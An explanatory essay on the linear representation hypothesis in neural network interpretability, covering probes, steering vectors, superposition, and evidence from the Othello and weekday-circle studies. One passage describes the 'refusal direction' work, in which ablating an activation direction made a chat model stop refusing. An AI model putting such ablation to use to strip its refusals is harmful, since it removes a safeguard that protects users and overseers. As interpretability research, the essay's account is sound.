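# The linear representation hypothesis: working assumption or empirical claim?

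## What does the linear representation hypothesis say, and in what two ways can it be held?

The linear representation hypothesis is that a running neural network encodes each thing it tracks (such as the language of a text, its tone or its subject) as a direction in the space of its internal states, and encodes several things at once by adding their directions together. The hypothesis matters most in interpretability, where researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. It also matters to AI safety, where researchers would like to use interpretability to detect or change properties of a model that its output does not reveal. The term came into wide use only recently. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers on Google Scholar that had used it by the end of 2022, then 149 new ones in 2024 and 447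 in 2025.

### Activations, features and directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation with n numbers is a vector, or a point in n-dimensional space. In large models, n is in the thousands.

A feature is a property, of the input or of the model's own state, that researchers take the network to track: "this text is French" is one, "this text is formal" another. On a given text each feature has a strength, which is zero when the property is absent. The hypothesis assigns each feature one fixed direction, the same for every text, and builds the activation like this:

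activation = bias + (strength of feature 1 × direction of feature 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction of feature 2) + …

In symbols, a = b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where the bias b is a vector that does not depend on the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote the formula without a bias in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), later noted that a bias can shift the zero point for all features. He also restated the formula as two requirements, that features combine by addition and that a feature grows stronger as its vector is scaled up.

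The features themselves can be complex. A network may need several layers of non-linear computation to work out whether a text is French. The hypothesis requires only the last step, from the strengths to the activation, to be linear. It still rules out some encodings, such as one that represents "French" along one direction in formal texts and a quite different one in casual texts, because then no single direction would stand for French.

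### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that an activation has just two numbers, that the bias is zero, and that the network tracks two features. "French" has direction (1, 0) and "formal" has direction (0.6, 0.8). A text with French strength 2 and formal strength 1 gives the activation

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

Adding a multiple of (1, 0) makes the state "more French" without changing its formality. For example, adding 3 × (1, 0) produces (5.6, 0.8), the activation that French strength 5 and formal strength 1 would have given.

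To read a feature's strength back out of the activation, a linear reader multiplies each number by a weight and sums the results. Using the French direction itself, (1, 0), as the weights for French returns 2.6, which is 0.6 too high because the formal direction points partly the same way. The weights (1, −0.75) return 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct strength. They work for every mixture of the two features because they give 1 on the French direction and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on the formal one. By the same reasoning, the weights (0, 1.25) read formality.

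So the vector used to read a feature may differ from the one used to write it, and writing with the reading vector can change other features. Adding the reading vector (1, −0.75) to the original activation gives (3.6, 0.05), which corresponds to a French strength of about 3.56 and a formal strength of about 0.06. This makes the state more French but removes nearly all its formality.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, draw the same picture with "cat" and "happy". Their name for the writing vector is a representation vector, and for the reading vector a probe vector. For accurate readings, they show, each feature's probe vector has to stand nearly at right angles to the representation vectors of the other features. The representation vectors themselves may lie close together. In one deliberately strange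 construction of theirs, a feature's own probe and representation vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and the readings still come out right. The strangeness disappears if all the vectors have length close to 1, in which case reading and writing directions nearly coincide. (The French probe above has length 1.25.)

Two features can be read exactly from two dimensions, but a third generally can't be added without interference. If we add "legal", with direction (0, 1), the French probe shifts by −0.75 for every unit of "legal", and no pair of weights can respond to French while ignoring both of the others. A network may still gain by storing the third feature if the three seldom occur together. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover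 them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them.

Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k out of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read every feature linearly with a small error. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided few are active on any one text.

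### Three tools and what each one needs

A linear probe is a classifier or regression that reads a feature from an activation by a weighted sum, as the weights (1, −0.75) did above. A researcher collects activations for texts with known labels, fits the weights, and checks the accuracy on texts not used in the fitting. Probing requires only that some weighted sum can read the feature, regardless of how the network wrote it.

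Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what a network's intermediate layers contribute. They found that linear separability increased steadily from layer to layer, and attributed this to the last layer, where the network's design requires linear separability.

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. A common way to compute one is to take the average activation over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Steering works only if features can be written linearly, which means that adding the vector strengthens the intended feature without disturbing the others.

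That method can fail even where the hypothesis holds. If the French texts in a sample are also the formal ones, the difference between the averages may be (2.6, 0.8), and steering with it adds formality along with French. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even when a concept is linearly present, the direction recovered from limited data can mix in other things that co-occur with it.

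A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder computes a strength for every direction and sets most strengths to zero. Its decoder then multiplies each remaining strength by its direction and adds the results. Because the method uses no labels, it relies on the whole additive formula, for both reading and writing features, and on the premise that few features are active at a time. The best-known direction found this way represents the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Lee and colleagues recount that when researchers increased the strength of that direction, the model's text drifted towards the bridge.

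### From word vectors to a named hypothesis

The idea goes back to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent single words at the input of a language model. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took such vectors from a network they had trained on 320 million words of broadcast news, and noticed that pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen".

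They tested the observation with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", computing b − a + c from the words' vectors and choosing the word whose vector pointed most nearly the same way. With their largest vectors, this method correctly answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" Guessing would be correct a small fraction of a percent of the time.

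The evidence was weaker than the famous example suggests. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that the test can succeed without any consistent offset between pairs, because the right answer is often the nearest neighbour of c. The usual procedure also excludes the three question words as answers. Without that exclusion, accuracy in Linzen's experiments fell to zero in 9 of the 15 categories of a standard test set, according to *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019). Accuracy also depended on the choice of questions. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on earlier analogy tests and under 30% on a larger benchmark, Lee and colleagues report.

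Still, similar findings appeared elsewhere. Researchers did vector arithmetic on the internal states of image generators and found single neurons that responded to recognisable things such as curves. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, drew from these results the general claim that a network's states break up into features that one can understand independently, and that each feature corresponds to a direction. They stressed that the claim was not trivial, and thought that both the evidence and theoretical arguments supported it. Their paper popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis" in machine learning, although psychologists had used it as early as 1976 for a theory that people place numbers along an imagined line.

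### How much is linear: the weak and strong forms

The claim that networks represent features as directions is ambiguous about how many features it covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith separated two versions that people had been conflating. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative.

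He argued that a long list of linear features does not establish the strong form, because those features may not be typical. A chess program might move its knights legally through a mix of circuits and heuristics, without any direction that represents the rule for knights. He also distinguished linearity from intelligibility. Even if every feature were a direction, some directions could mean nothing to a human reader, just as a loop counter makes sense only to someone who knows the surrounding program.

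One well-established non-linear feature refutes the claim that all features are represented linearly, and enough of them would undermine the claim that the vast majority are. Such features don't refute the weak form, which claims only that some features are represented linearly. Lee and colleagues object that a defender of the weak form can always answer that a non-linear feature was never among the "some", which makes the weak form harder to test than the stronger claims.

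### Working assumption or empirical claim

The weak and strong forms differ over how much of a network is linear. A separate question is what a researcher commits to by invoking either form.

One researcher treats the hypothesis as a working assumption, building the tools that linearity would justify and seeing how well they work. Philosophers would call this instrumentalism, because the results justify the assumption and the researcher need not believe it is true. Another researcher treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that networks do encode information this way, which evidence could show to be false. An instrumentalist would have reason to drop linearity if the tools stopped working or some non-linear method worked better. For someone making the empirical claim, showing that the network encodes the feature in some other way is reason enough, even if the linear tools remain useful.

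Both attitudes appear in recent work on steering, often in the background paragraph that introduces the hypothesis. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls it a "foundational assumption" of steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* describes it as a claim that empirical work overwhelmingly supports. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses it as an assumed link between properties of the input and activations. Trained networks require such an assumption because their feature directions can't be looked up among the parameters, as they can in a toy model.

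Some authors treat the hypothesis as both a working assumption and an empirical claim. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call it a useful simplification and also judge that the evidence largely supports it in many contexts. Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they used the term and found that a substantial fraction used it mainly as a methodological assumption, to justify probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders.

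A researcher can assume or assert either form of the hypothesis. An engineer who fits a sparse autoencoder to all of a model's activations is assuming something close to the strong form, perhaps without believing it. A cautious scientist may assert only that a particular model encodes a particular feature linearly.

A probe result from the board game Othello illustrates the difference. Researchers trained a small language model on records of Othello moves, without showing it a board, and then tried to recover the board from its activations. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead labelled each stone by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers, according to Lee and colleagues' summary. The labels matter because the players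 alternate. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a stone's colour depends on the combination of who owns it and whose turn it is, and cannot be computed as a weighted sum of those two facts.

An engineer who treats the hypothesis as a working assumption would describe this as a successful search. She fitted linear probes because she assumed linearity, tried other labels when the first ones failed, and now has a probe that reads the board correctly 99% of the time on games like those in the test. If no labels had worked, she would have switched to a non-linear probe, which is less convenient.

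A scientist with an empirical claim would say that this model, at its fourth layer, encodes the ownership of stones linearly. He would also have to account for the 62–75% result, which, taken at face value, is evidence that the model does not encode colour linearly. If his claim had covered colour, that result would still count against it, despite the new labels. The 99% result supports a formation claim, that the feature can be read linearly from the activation, but it leaves open the use claim, that the model's later computation relies on that linear encoding. To test the use claim, he would have to change a stone's owner by editing the activation along the direction that writes ownership, and check whether the model then chooses moves that are legal on the altered board.

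## What must be specified before the claim can be tested?

The scientist's claim about the Othello model was falsifiable because he specified the model, layer and feature he meant. Most statements of the linear representation hypothesis specify none of these. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) observes that researchers often invoke the hypothesis informally or leave it implicit. In a short talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) recalled that he had set out to learn whether the hypothesis was true, but quickly gave up and began asking what it meant.

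The weak form of the hypothesis is that some features are represented as single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reports that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it for calendar arithmetic. This counts against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against the weak form, because nobody had specified that the days of the week were among the features it covers.

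Lee and colleagues point out that evidence about one feature does not justify a claim about another, even when the two share a name. One group studied gender as the step from "king" to "queen", while another studied gender bias in sentences about, for example, asking a nurse a question. Finding a direction for the first does not show that one exists for the second. Results from one language model also may not hold for the next, because each new model has a new activation space.

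### Fixing the setting and the tolerance

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with claims about one feature at a time. A researcher first fixes the setting:

- the model, M
- the location, l, meaning the layer and the token position or positions that supply the activation
- the feature, f
- the distribution of inputs, D, on which the claim is to hold.

She then makes the feature something she can score. This takes a correct label y(x) for every input x, a loss ℓ that measures how far a prediction is from the label, and a tolerance ε for the average loss she will accept. If emb(x) stands for the activation at location l, the formation claim is that there are weights W and a bias b for which

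average over x from D of ℓ(W · emb(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε.

The claim is that, on inputs of the stated kind, some linear reader predicts the feature from the activation with an average error no larger than the tolerance.

The Othello results show how passing or failing depends on the tolerance. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is 1 minus the accuracy. With a tolerance of 0.05, the owner of a stone passes, because the probe's accuracy of 99% at the fourth layer means a loss of 0.01. The colour of a stone fails, because accuracies of 62–75% mean losses of 0.25 to 0.38. Both features would pass at a tolerance of 0.4 and fail at 0.005, so the test is only meaningful if researchers choose the tolerance before they see the accuracy.

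The choice of inputs and loss matters as much. If 2% of the texts in D are French, a reader with zero weights and a bias that makes it always output "not French" has a loss of 0.02, so it passes at a tolerance of 0.05 without using the activation. The definition allows this, so a researcher testing a rare feature needs a balanced set of texts, or a loss that penalises missed examples of the feature more heavily.

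The use claim applies only to a feature that has passed the formation test. The researcher specifies an edit to the activation, runs the rest of the network on the edited version, and checks whether the output changes as it would have if the feature had been different. The edit may add a vector or swap in values from another input, as in a method by Geiger and colleagues that rotates the activation, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those from the other input, and rotates back. The definition sets no threshold for passing this test. If editing the activation to change a stone's owner led the Othello model to output a legal move on the altered board 80% of the time, the researcher would have to choose her own threshold to call that a pass.

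The two claims need separate tests because a probe can detect a property that the network does not represent as a feature. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, discusses a toy network that represents pairs of colour and shape. If one neuron responds to red squares and another to red circles, a linear probe can detect "red" by adding up the red neurons. The essay concludes that the network should not be understood as having a "red" feature, even though "red" passes the formation test.

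Specifying these details makes a claim testable by narrowing it. Testing one feature in one model leaves endlessly many others untested, a burden that Lee and colleagues themselves describe for the weak form. Someone can still make a claim about the vast majority of features, but they must list those features in advance and say what share of them must pass.

### Why a significance test is not enough

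A statistical hypothesis is narrower than a scientific one, because it is a statement that a researcher tests on data against a null hypothesis. A few papers treat linearity in this way. Guo and colleagues (2025), for example, found that embeddings fitted a linear, additive pattern significantly better when paired with their true attributes, such as gender, age and occupation, than when paired at random. Reizinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether linear probes on the second-to-last layer of two vision models could predict an object's size or position in an image better than chance.

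Lee and colleagues see two difficulties with treating the hypothesis only in this sense. First, a researcher has to base the null hypothesis on an assumption about how activations would look without linear structure. Rejecting it shows only that the activations don't look that way (for example, that they don't follow a multivariate normal distribution), which is a much weaker conclusion than that features are directions. Second, the tests depend on assumptions about how the data arose that are hard to justify beyond the dataset at hand.

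A third difficulty is that a probe can beat chance and still make many errors. If black and white stones were equally common, a colour probe that was right about 620 of 1,000 independently chosen stones would beat guessing by more than seven standard errors, but it would still be wrong about 38% of them. This result would count as evidence of linear structure under a significance test, yet the probe would fail the formation test above.

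Lee and colleagues accept that such tests give concrete results under clear assumptions. Their own definition also needs statistics, because nobody can measure the average loss over all of D. If 1,000 test cases produce 10 errors, the estimated loss is 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.003, so a true loss above a tolerance of 0.05 is very unlikely. Here the null hypothesis is that the loss exceeds the tolerance, so rejecting it directly supports the claim.

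### Three notions that meet at the last layer

Another way to make the hypothesis precise is to ask what "linear" means in practice. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three notions that other researchers had used side by side:

- **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all differ along one direction.
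- **Measurement:** a linear probe can predict the concept's value.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They showed that, under certain conditions, the three coincide at the point where a language model chooses its next word. There the model has one vector λ for the text so far and one vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. It takes the dot product of λ with each γ, and a function called softmax turns the results into probabilities. When we compare two words, softmax's normalising term cancels, which leaves

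log (probability of "queen" / probability of "king") = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Suppose the subspace notion holds for gender, so that every such difference is a positive multiple of one direction g. The multiple may vary from pair to pair. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" is then a positive multiple of λ · g, which makes g a linear probe for the concept. The equation relating the log-odds to these differences is true of any model with this kind of output, whatever the model has learned, but the premise that the pairs share a direction could be false.

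The intervention result depends on which concepts can vary independently, a property Park and colleagues call causal separability. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" supply all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable. Two texts can differ only in how likely they make a female word, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", and s is the direction from the first text's vector to the second's. Park and colleagues prove that s has a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept separable from gender. Adding s to λ therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but does not change the odds of "King" against "king", which depend on capitalisation.

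So g reads gender and s writes it, and the two can point in different directions, like the probe and steering vectors for French. To connect them, Park and colleagues choose an inner product, the rule that fixes lengths and angles, under which separable concepts are at right angles. They show that this inner product converts g into s, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the whole space. To estimate it, they also assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated in a word picked at random from the vocabulary. Many inner products satisfy their conditions, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them, so they used a simple one based on the covariance of the word vectors.

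In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, the word pairs for 26 of 27 concepts lined up better than random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. Golechha and colleagues argued that random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces too, and that rescaling by the covariance can produce the same pattern.

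The theorem is often cited, but it covers only the last layer because its derivation uses the softmax step. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers, where most probing and steering takes place. The word-pair method also has no obvious way to handle a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite.

Lee and colleagues link measurement to intervention in a way that holds at any layer. If v is a feature's direction, adding α times v to an activation raises its dot product with v by α times the squared length of v. Because this is arithmetic, it holds for any vector in any network, including an untrained one, and so cannot show that the rest of the network responds to the change.

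### Addition and scaling

The circular representation of weekdays led Chris Olah to concede, in a July 2024 note for Anthropic, that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second claim much deeper and identified it with his two requirements, "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling".

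Features arranged in a circle can satisfy both addition and scaling. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven directions in a plane. A stronger "Tuesday" lies further out along the Tuesday direction, and the network adds the resulting vector to those for other features. Each day then behaves like a one-dimensional feature, although no single direction stands for "day of the week". Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change. If addition or scaling failed, he wrote that it would be "back to the drawing board", because researchers would have to rethink how to understand a network's weights, among other things.

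Scaling would fail if the vector for "French" changed direction as a text became more strongly French. Addition would fail if the activation for a formal French text differed from the sum of the "French" part, the "formal" part and the bias. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* gives a formula that sums one fixed vector for each concept present, with no term for how strongly the concept is present, so it can be used to test addition but not scaling.

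To observe either failure, a researcher has to know the features' strengths without inferring them from the activation. Otherwise the formula always fits, because any activation in n dimensions can be written as a weighted sum of n independent directions. Olah left open how to measure strength. He considered also requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but wasn't confident that this belonged in the definition.

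### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function from texts to numbers. This function exists independently of any language model, so the feature's strengths are known before anyone looks at an activation. They also separate the hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that the model stores features according to the additive formula for the activation. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature can be read with a single probe vector, whose dot product with the activation stays within ε of the feature's true strength on every text in a given set. The probe fails if it misses by ε or more on even one of those texts, whereas Lee and colleagues' formation claim allows some large errors as long as the average is small.

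Elhage and colleagues treated the two claims as going together because a neuron in the next layer can select any feature that the previous layer stores linearly. Garg and colleagues show that reading features linearly requires more than storing them linearly. In the two-dimensional example with the third feature "legal", if at most one feature is active at a time, the activation (0, 2) can only mean "legal" at strength 2, yet the formality probe returns 2.5 instead of 0. A non-linear rule recovers the stored features exactly, but the linear probes give wrong values.

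Suppose that a network stores m features and that at most k are active on any text. If the method for reading the features from an activation can be non-linear, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover them exactly. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals with few non-zero parts from few measurements. One such method searches for the feature strengths that reproduce the activation and have the smallest total absolute value.

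Because a linear reader can't search, every other active feature adds some interference to its result, and in the worst case all the interference has the same sign. To keep the total below ε, the interference from each feature has to stay below about ε/k. Random directions achieve this when the number of dimensions is on the order of log m divided by (ε/k)², which gives the k² log m bound. Garg and colleagues also prove that, for tolerances that aren't too small, no arrangement does much better, since any arrangement needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions.

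For a million features with 10 active at once, the non-linear formula gives about 115, and the two linear formulas give about 500 (necessary) and 1,380 (sufficient). With 20 active, the non-linear figure rises to about 216, and the linear ones to about 1,440 and 5,530. These figures are not actual layer sizes, because the formulas omit constant factors that depend partly on the tolerance. They do show that the layer size needed for linear reading grows much faster than the size needed for non-linear reading as more features become active together.

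The lower bound also applies when features are either present or absent and the probe only has to classify them. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe doesn't help much. A layer could therefore store its features by pure addition and still hold too many for linear probes to read, so a failed probe refutes linear access in that setting but not linear storage.

### Probes and steering vectors as different objects

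Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that even "direction" is ambiguous. It can refer to a steering vector, which is a displacement added to an activation, or to a probe, which maps an activation to a number. Although these are different kinds of object, programs store both as lists of n numbers, and researchers routinely compare the two or use probe weights for steering.

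Steering vectors and probes change differently when we describe the same activations in other units. For example, the French probe (1, −0.75) returns 2 for the activation (2.6, 0.8), and the French steering vector is (1, 0). If we rescale the first coordinate so that its value doubles, the activation becomes (5.2, 0.8) and the steering vector becomes (2, 0). The probe's first number has to halve, giving (0.5, −0.75), for the probe to still return 2. The angle between the steering vector and the probe grows from about 37° to about 56°, although only the units have changed.

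In general, if a matrix A transforms the activations, steering vectors also transform by A, but probes transform by its inverse transpose. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions no rule can convert every probe into a non-zero steering vector consistently under all such transformations. An inner product provides a conversion, but choosing one adds an assumption, and Park and colleagues made theirs explicit.

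Attention in transformers provides a real example of a change of units. The dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector helps to determine how much one token affects another. In the standard design, one can transform all of an attention head's queries by an invertible matrix, and its keys by the inverse transpose, without changing the model's output. This can change the angles between keys, so those angles cannot be facts about what the model computes. The transformation does not affect the main stream of activations between layers, so it does not undermine claims about angles there.

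Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should specify four things: the changes that count as mere redescription (G), the kind of object the claim is about (M), the procedure that produces it (F), and the property claimed for it (P). They use the "refusal direction", a well-known result by Arditi and colleagues, to show what goes wrong when these are left unspecified. Arditi's team subtracted a chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector made the model refuse, and removing each activation's component along it made the model stop refusing.

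Adding the vector moved the activation by a distance proportional to the vector's length. Removing it depended only on the line the vector lies on, because the vector was first scaled to length 1. Both interventions worked, and Yao and colleagues don't dispute either result. They object that one result concerns a displacement of a particular size and the other a line, so the combined conclusion, that a single direction mediates refusal, is stronger than what either result establishes.

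One reply is that training produces one particular network, and its geometry is a fact about that network even if other descriptions are possible. Yao and colleagues agree, but hold that the fact is about that set of parameters. They want to see it recur across training runs before anyone attributes it to something more general. This requirement changes little for an engineer who steers one model and measures the result, but matters most for a researcher who compares directions between models or who takes a probe's success as a reason to steer with its weights.

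### What would refute each version

The table gives, for each formulation, the kind of observation that would count against it.

| Formulation | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Weak form: some features are directions | None, as long as nobody names the features |
| Strong form: all features are directions | One feature that the network demonstrably encodes in another way |
| Formation claim, Lee and colleagues | The best linear reader's average loss on D exceeds the tolerance |
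| Use claim, Lee and colleagues | The specified edit does not change the output as a change in the feature would |
| Subspace notion, Park and colleagues | Differences between the concept's word pairs line up no better than those between random pairs |
| Intervention notion, Park and colleagues | Adding the vector fails to shift the concept, or also shifts a separable one |
| Addition and scaling, Olah at Anthropic | A feature's direction turns as it intensifies, or the activation for two features is not the sum of their parts |
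| Linear representation, Garg and colleagues | Two texts have the same strength on every feature but different activations |
| Linear accessibility, Garg and colleagues | No single probe vector stays within ε of the feature's strength on every text in the set |

The measurement notion has no row of its own because, at the last layer, it follows from the subspace notion.

It is hard to find evidence against linear representation because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. If two texts agree on every listed feature but their activations differ, a defender of the hypothesis can attribute the difference to a feature missing from the list. The defender can give the same reply when the parts attributed to the listed features don't add up to the activation. A researcher can block this form of the "some features" defence only by fixing the list beforehand and stating how much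 of the activation it must account for.

A related formulation, the linear subspace hypothesis, is that all of a model's information about a concept lies in one linear subspace, such as a line or a plane. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tests it by erasing a subspace and measuring how much information about the concept remains. For verbal number (whether a verb is singular or plural), erasure removed most of the information. The hypothesis, taken literally, requires a subspace whose erasure removes all of it, and a better choice of subspace might have done so. This formulation too needs a tolerance for how much information may remain. It also needs a limit on the size of the subspace, because the whole activation space is a subspace and trivially contains all the information.

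The formation claim is the easiest to refute in practice, but it is a claim that some linear reader exists, and one failed probe doesn't prove that none does. How strongly a failed probe counts against the claim depends on the loss. With squared error, a formula gives the best possible weights for the data, so a high loss on a large enough sample rules out every linear reader in that setting. When the loss counts wrong answers, no practical method guarantees the best weights in thousands of dimensions. The 62–75% accuracy for stone colour is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, against a linear encoding of colour in the Othello model.

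## What have tests of the claim found?

Researchers have tested both the formation claim and the use claim on the Othello model. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, reported that linear probes recovered the board poorly and non-linear probes did so well. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg raised the accuracy of linear probes from 62–75% to 99% by labelling stones "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The relabelled probes reached 99% by the fourth of the model's eight layers. At the lowest layer, the colour probe was barely more accurate than always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game, which gives 61.8%.

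They then tested whether the model uses these vectors. In each of 1,000 partly played games, they picked a stone and flipped its owner by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations at every layer. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's top N predictions, counting every illegal move included and every legal move missed as an error. The edit cut the average number of errors per board from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a stone cut it from 2.73 to 0.02. So vectors fitted to read the board from the activations also worked for editing it here, which the French and formal example showed is not guaranteed.

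The linear representation of the board does not explain all of the model's play. Late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model can use a simpler method to find legal moves once few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still worked in those positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model seems to use both methods.

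### Sentiment, place, time and truth

Evidence from language models trained on ordinary text is less complete, because the right answers are harder to define. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that a single direction, running from negative to positive, captured most of the sentiment across a range of tasks and models. To test whether a model used this direction, they removed each activation's component along it while the model classified sentences from film reviews. The model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. For example, a model that had been right 80% of the time on a balanced set would fall to about 57%.

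Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas alone. The models gather sentiment at punctuation marks and names, which carry no sentiment themselves, so a test of emotional words alone would have missed much of the encoding. The direction may also be incomplete. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event to investigate whether sentiment varies with usage in ways that one shared direction misses.

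Some models also encode place, time and truth linearly, according to Lee and colleagues. Gurnee and Tegmark found linear encodings of the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in LLaMA-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models. Nguyen and Leng found linear encodings of truthfulness and honesty in three sizes of LLaMA-2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Days of the week on a circle

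The best-known challenge from large language models concerns how they represent the calendar. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (earlier titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*), Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. Many two-dimensional features can be split into two simpler ones, each with its own direction, because the two vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or never occur together, like breeds of dog. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either of these ways. Their test measures how irreducible a feature is rather than whether it is, because real data never fit the definition exactly.

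In one test, researchers grouped similar directions from the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders had learned for two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28 for irreducibility, and each formed a circle in calendar order.

To test whether models use the circles that represent weekdays and months, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.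 GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

Whether the circles count against the hypothesis depends on what has to be linear. On a perfect circle with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so representing the weekly cycle takes both coordinates. A linear probe can still identify a single day. The weights (0.62, 0.78) give 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a cut-off of 0.8 identifies Tuesday. But no single direction represents "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, about 154° apart.

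The disagreement over whether the circles are linear is about the definition, since both sides accept the same data. Olah counts the circles as linear because they can satisfy addition and scaling. Scaling has some support, since Engels and colleagues found that the radius of the circle varies with a kind of intensity, which makes the full shape closer to a cone. They accept that the features are linear in the sense of lying in a low-dimensional linear subspace, but call them non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension, and the hypothesis has historically been that every feature lies along a line. Lee and colleagues likewise list the circles as counterexamples to the strong form.

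It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and could not tell whether few exist or their search was too weak. Other researchers have since reported spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and for the elements of the periodic table.

### Steering along the curve

If a model arranges a concept's values on a curve, adding a steering vector moves the activation off the curve. When the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes about 0.22 of the radius from the centre, which is equally far from every day. A path along the circle goes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

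Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths between activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the activations for questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's probability shifted from each value to the next in order. On the straight path, it jumped between values that were not neighbours, and near the midpoint an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any of the values.

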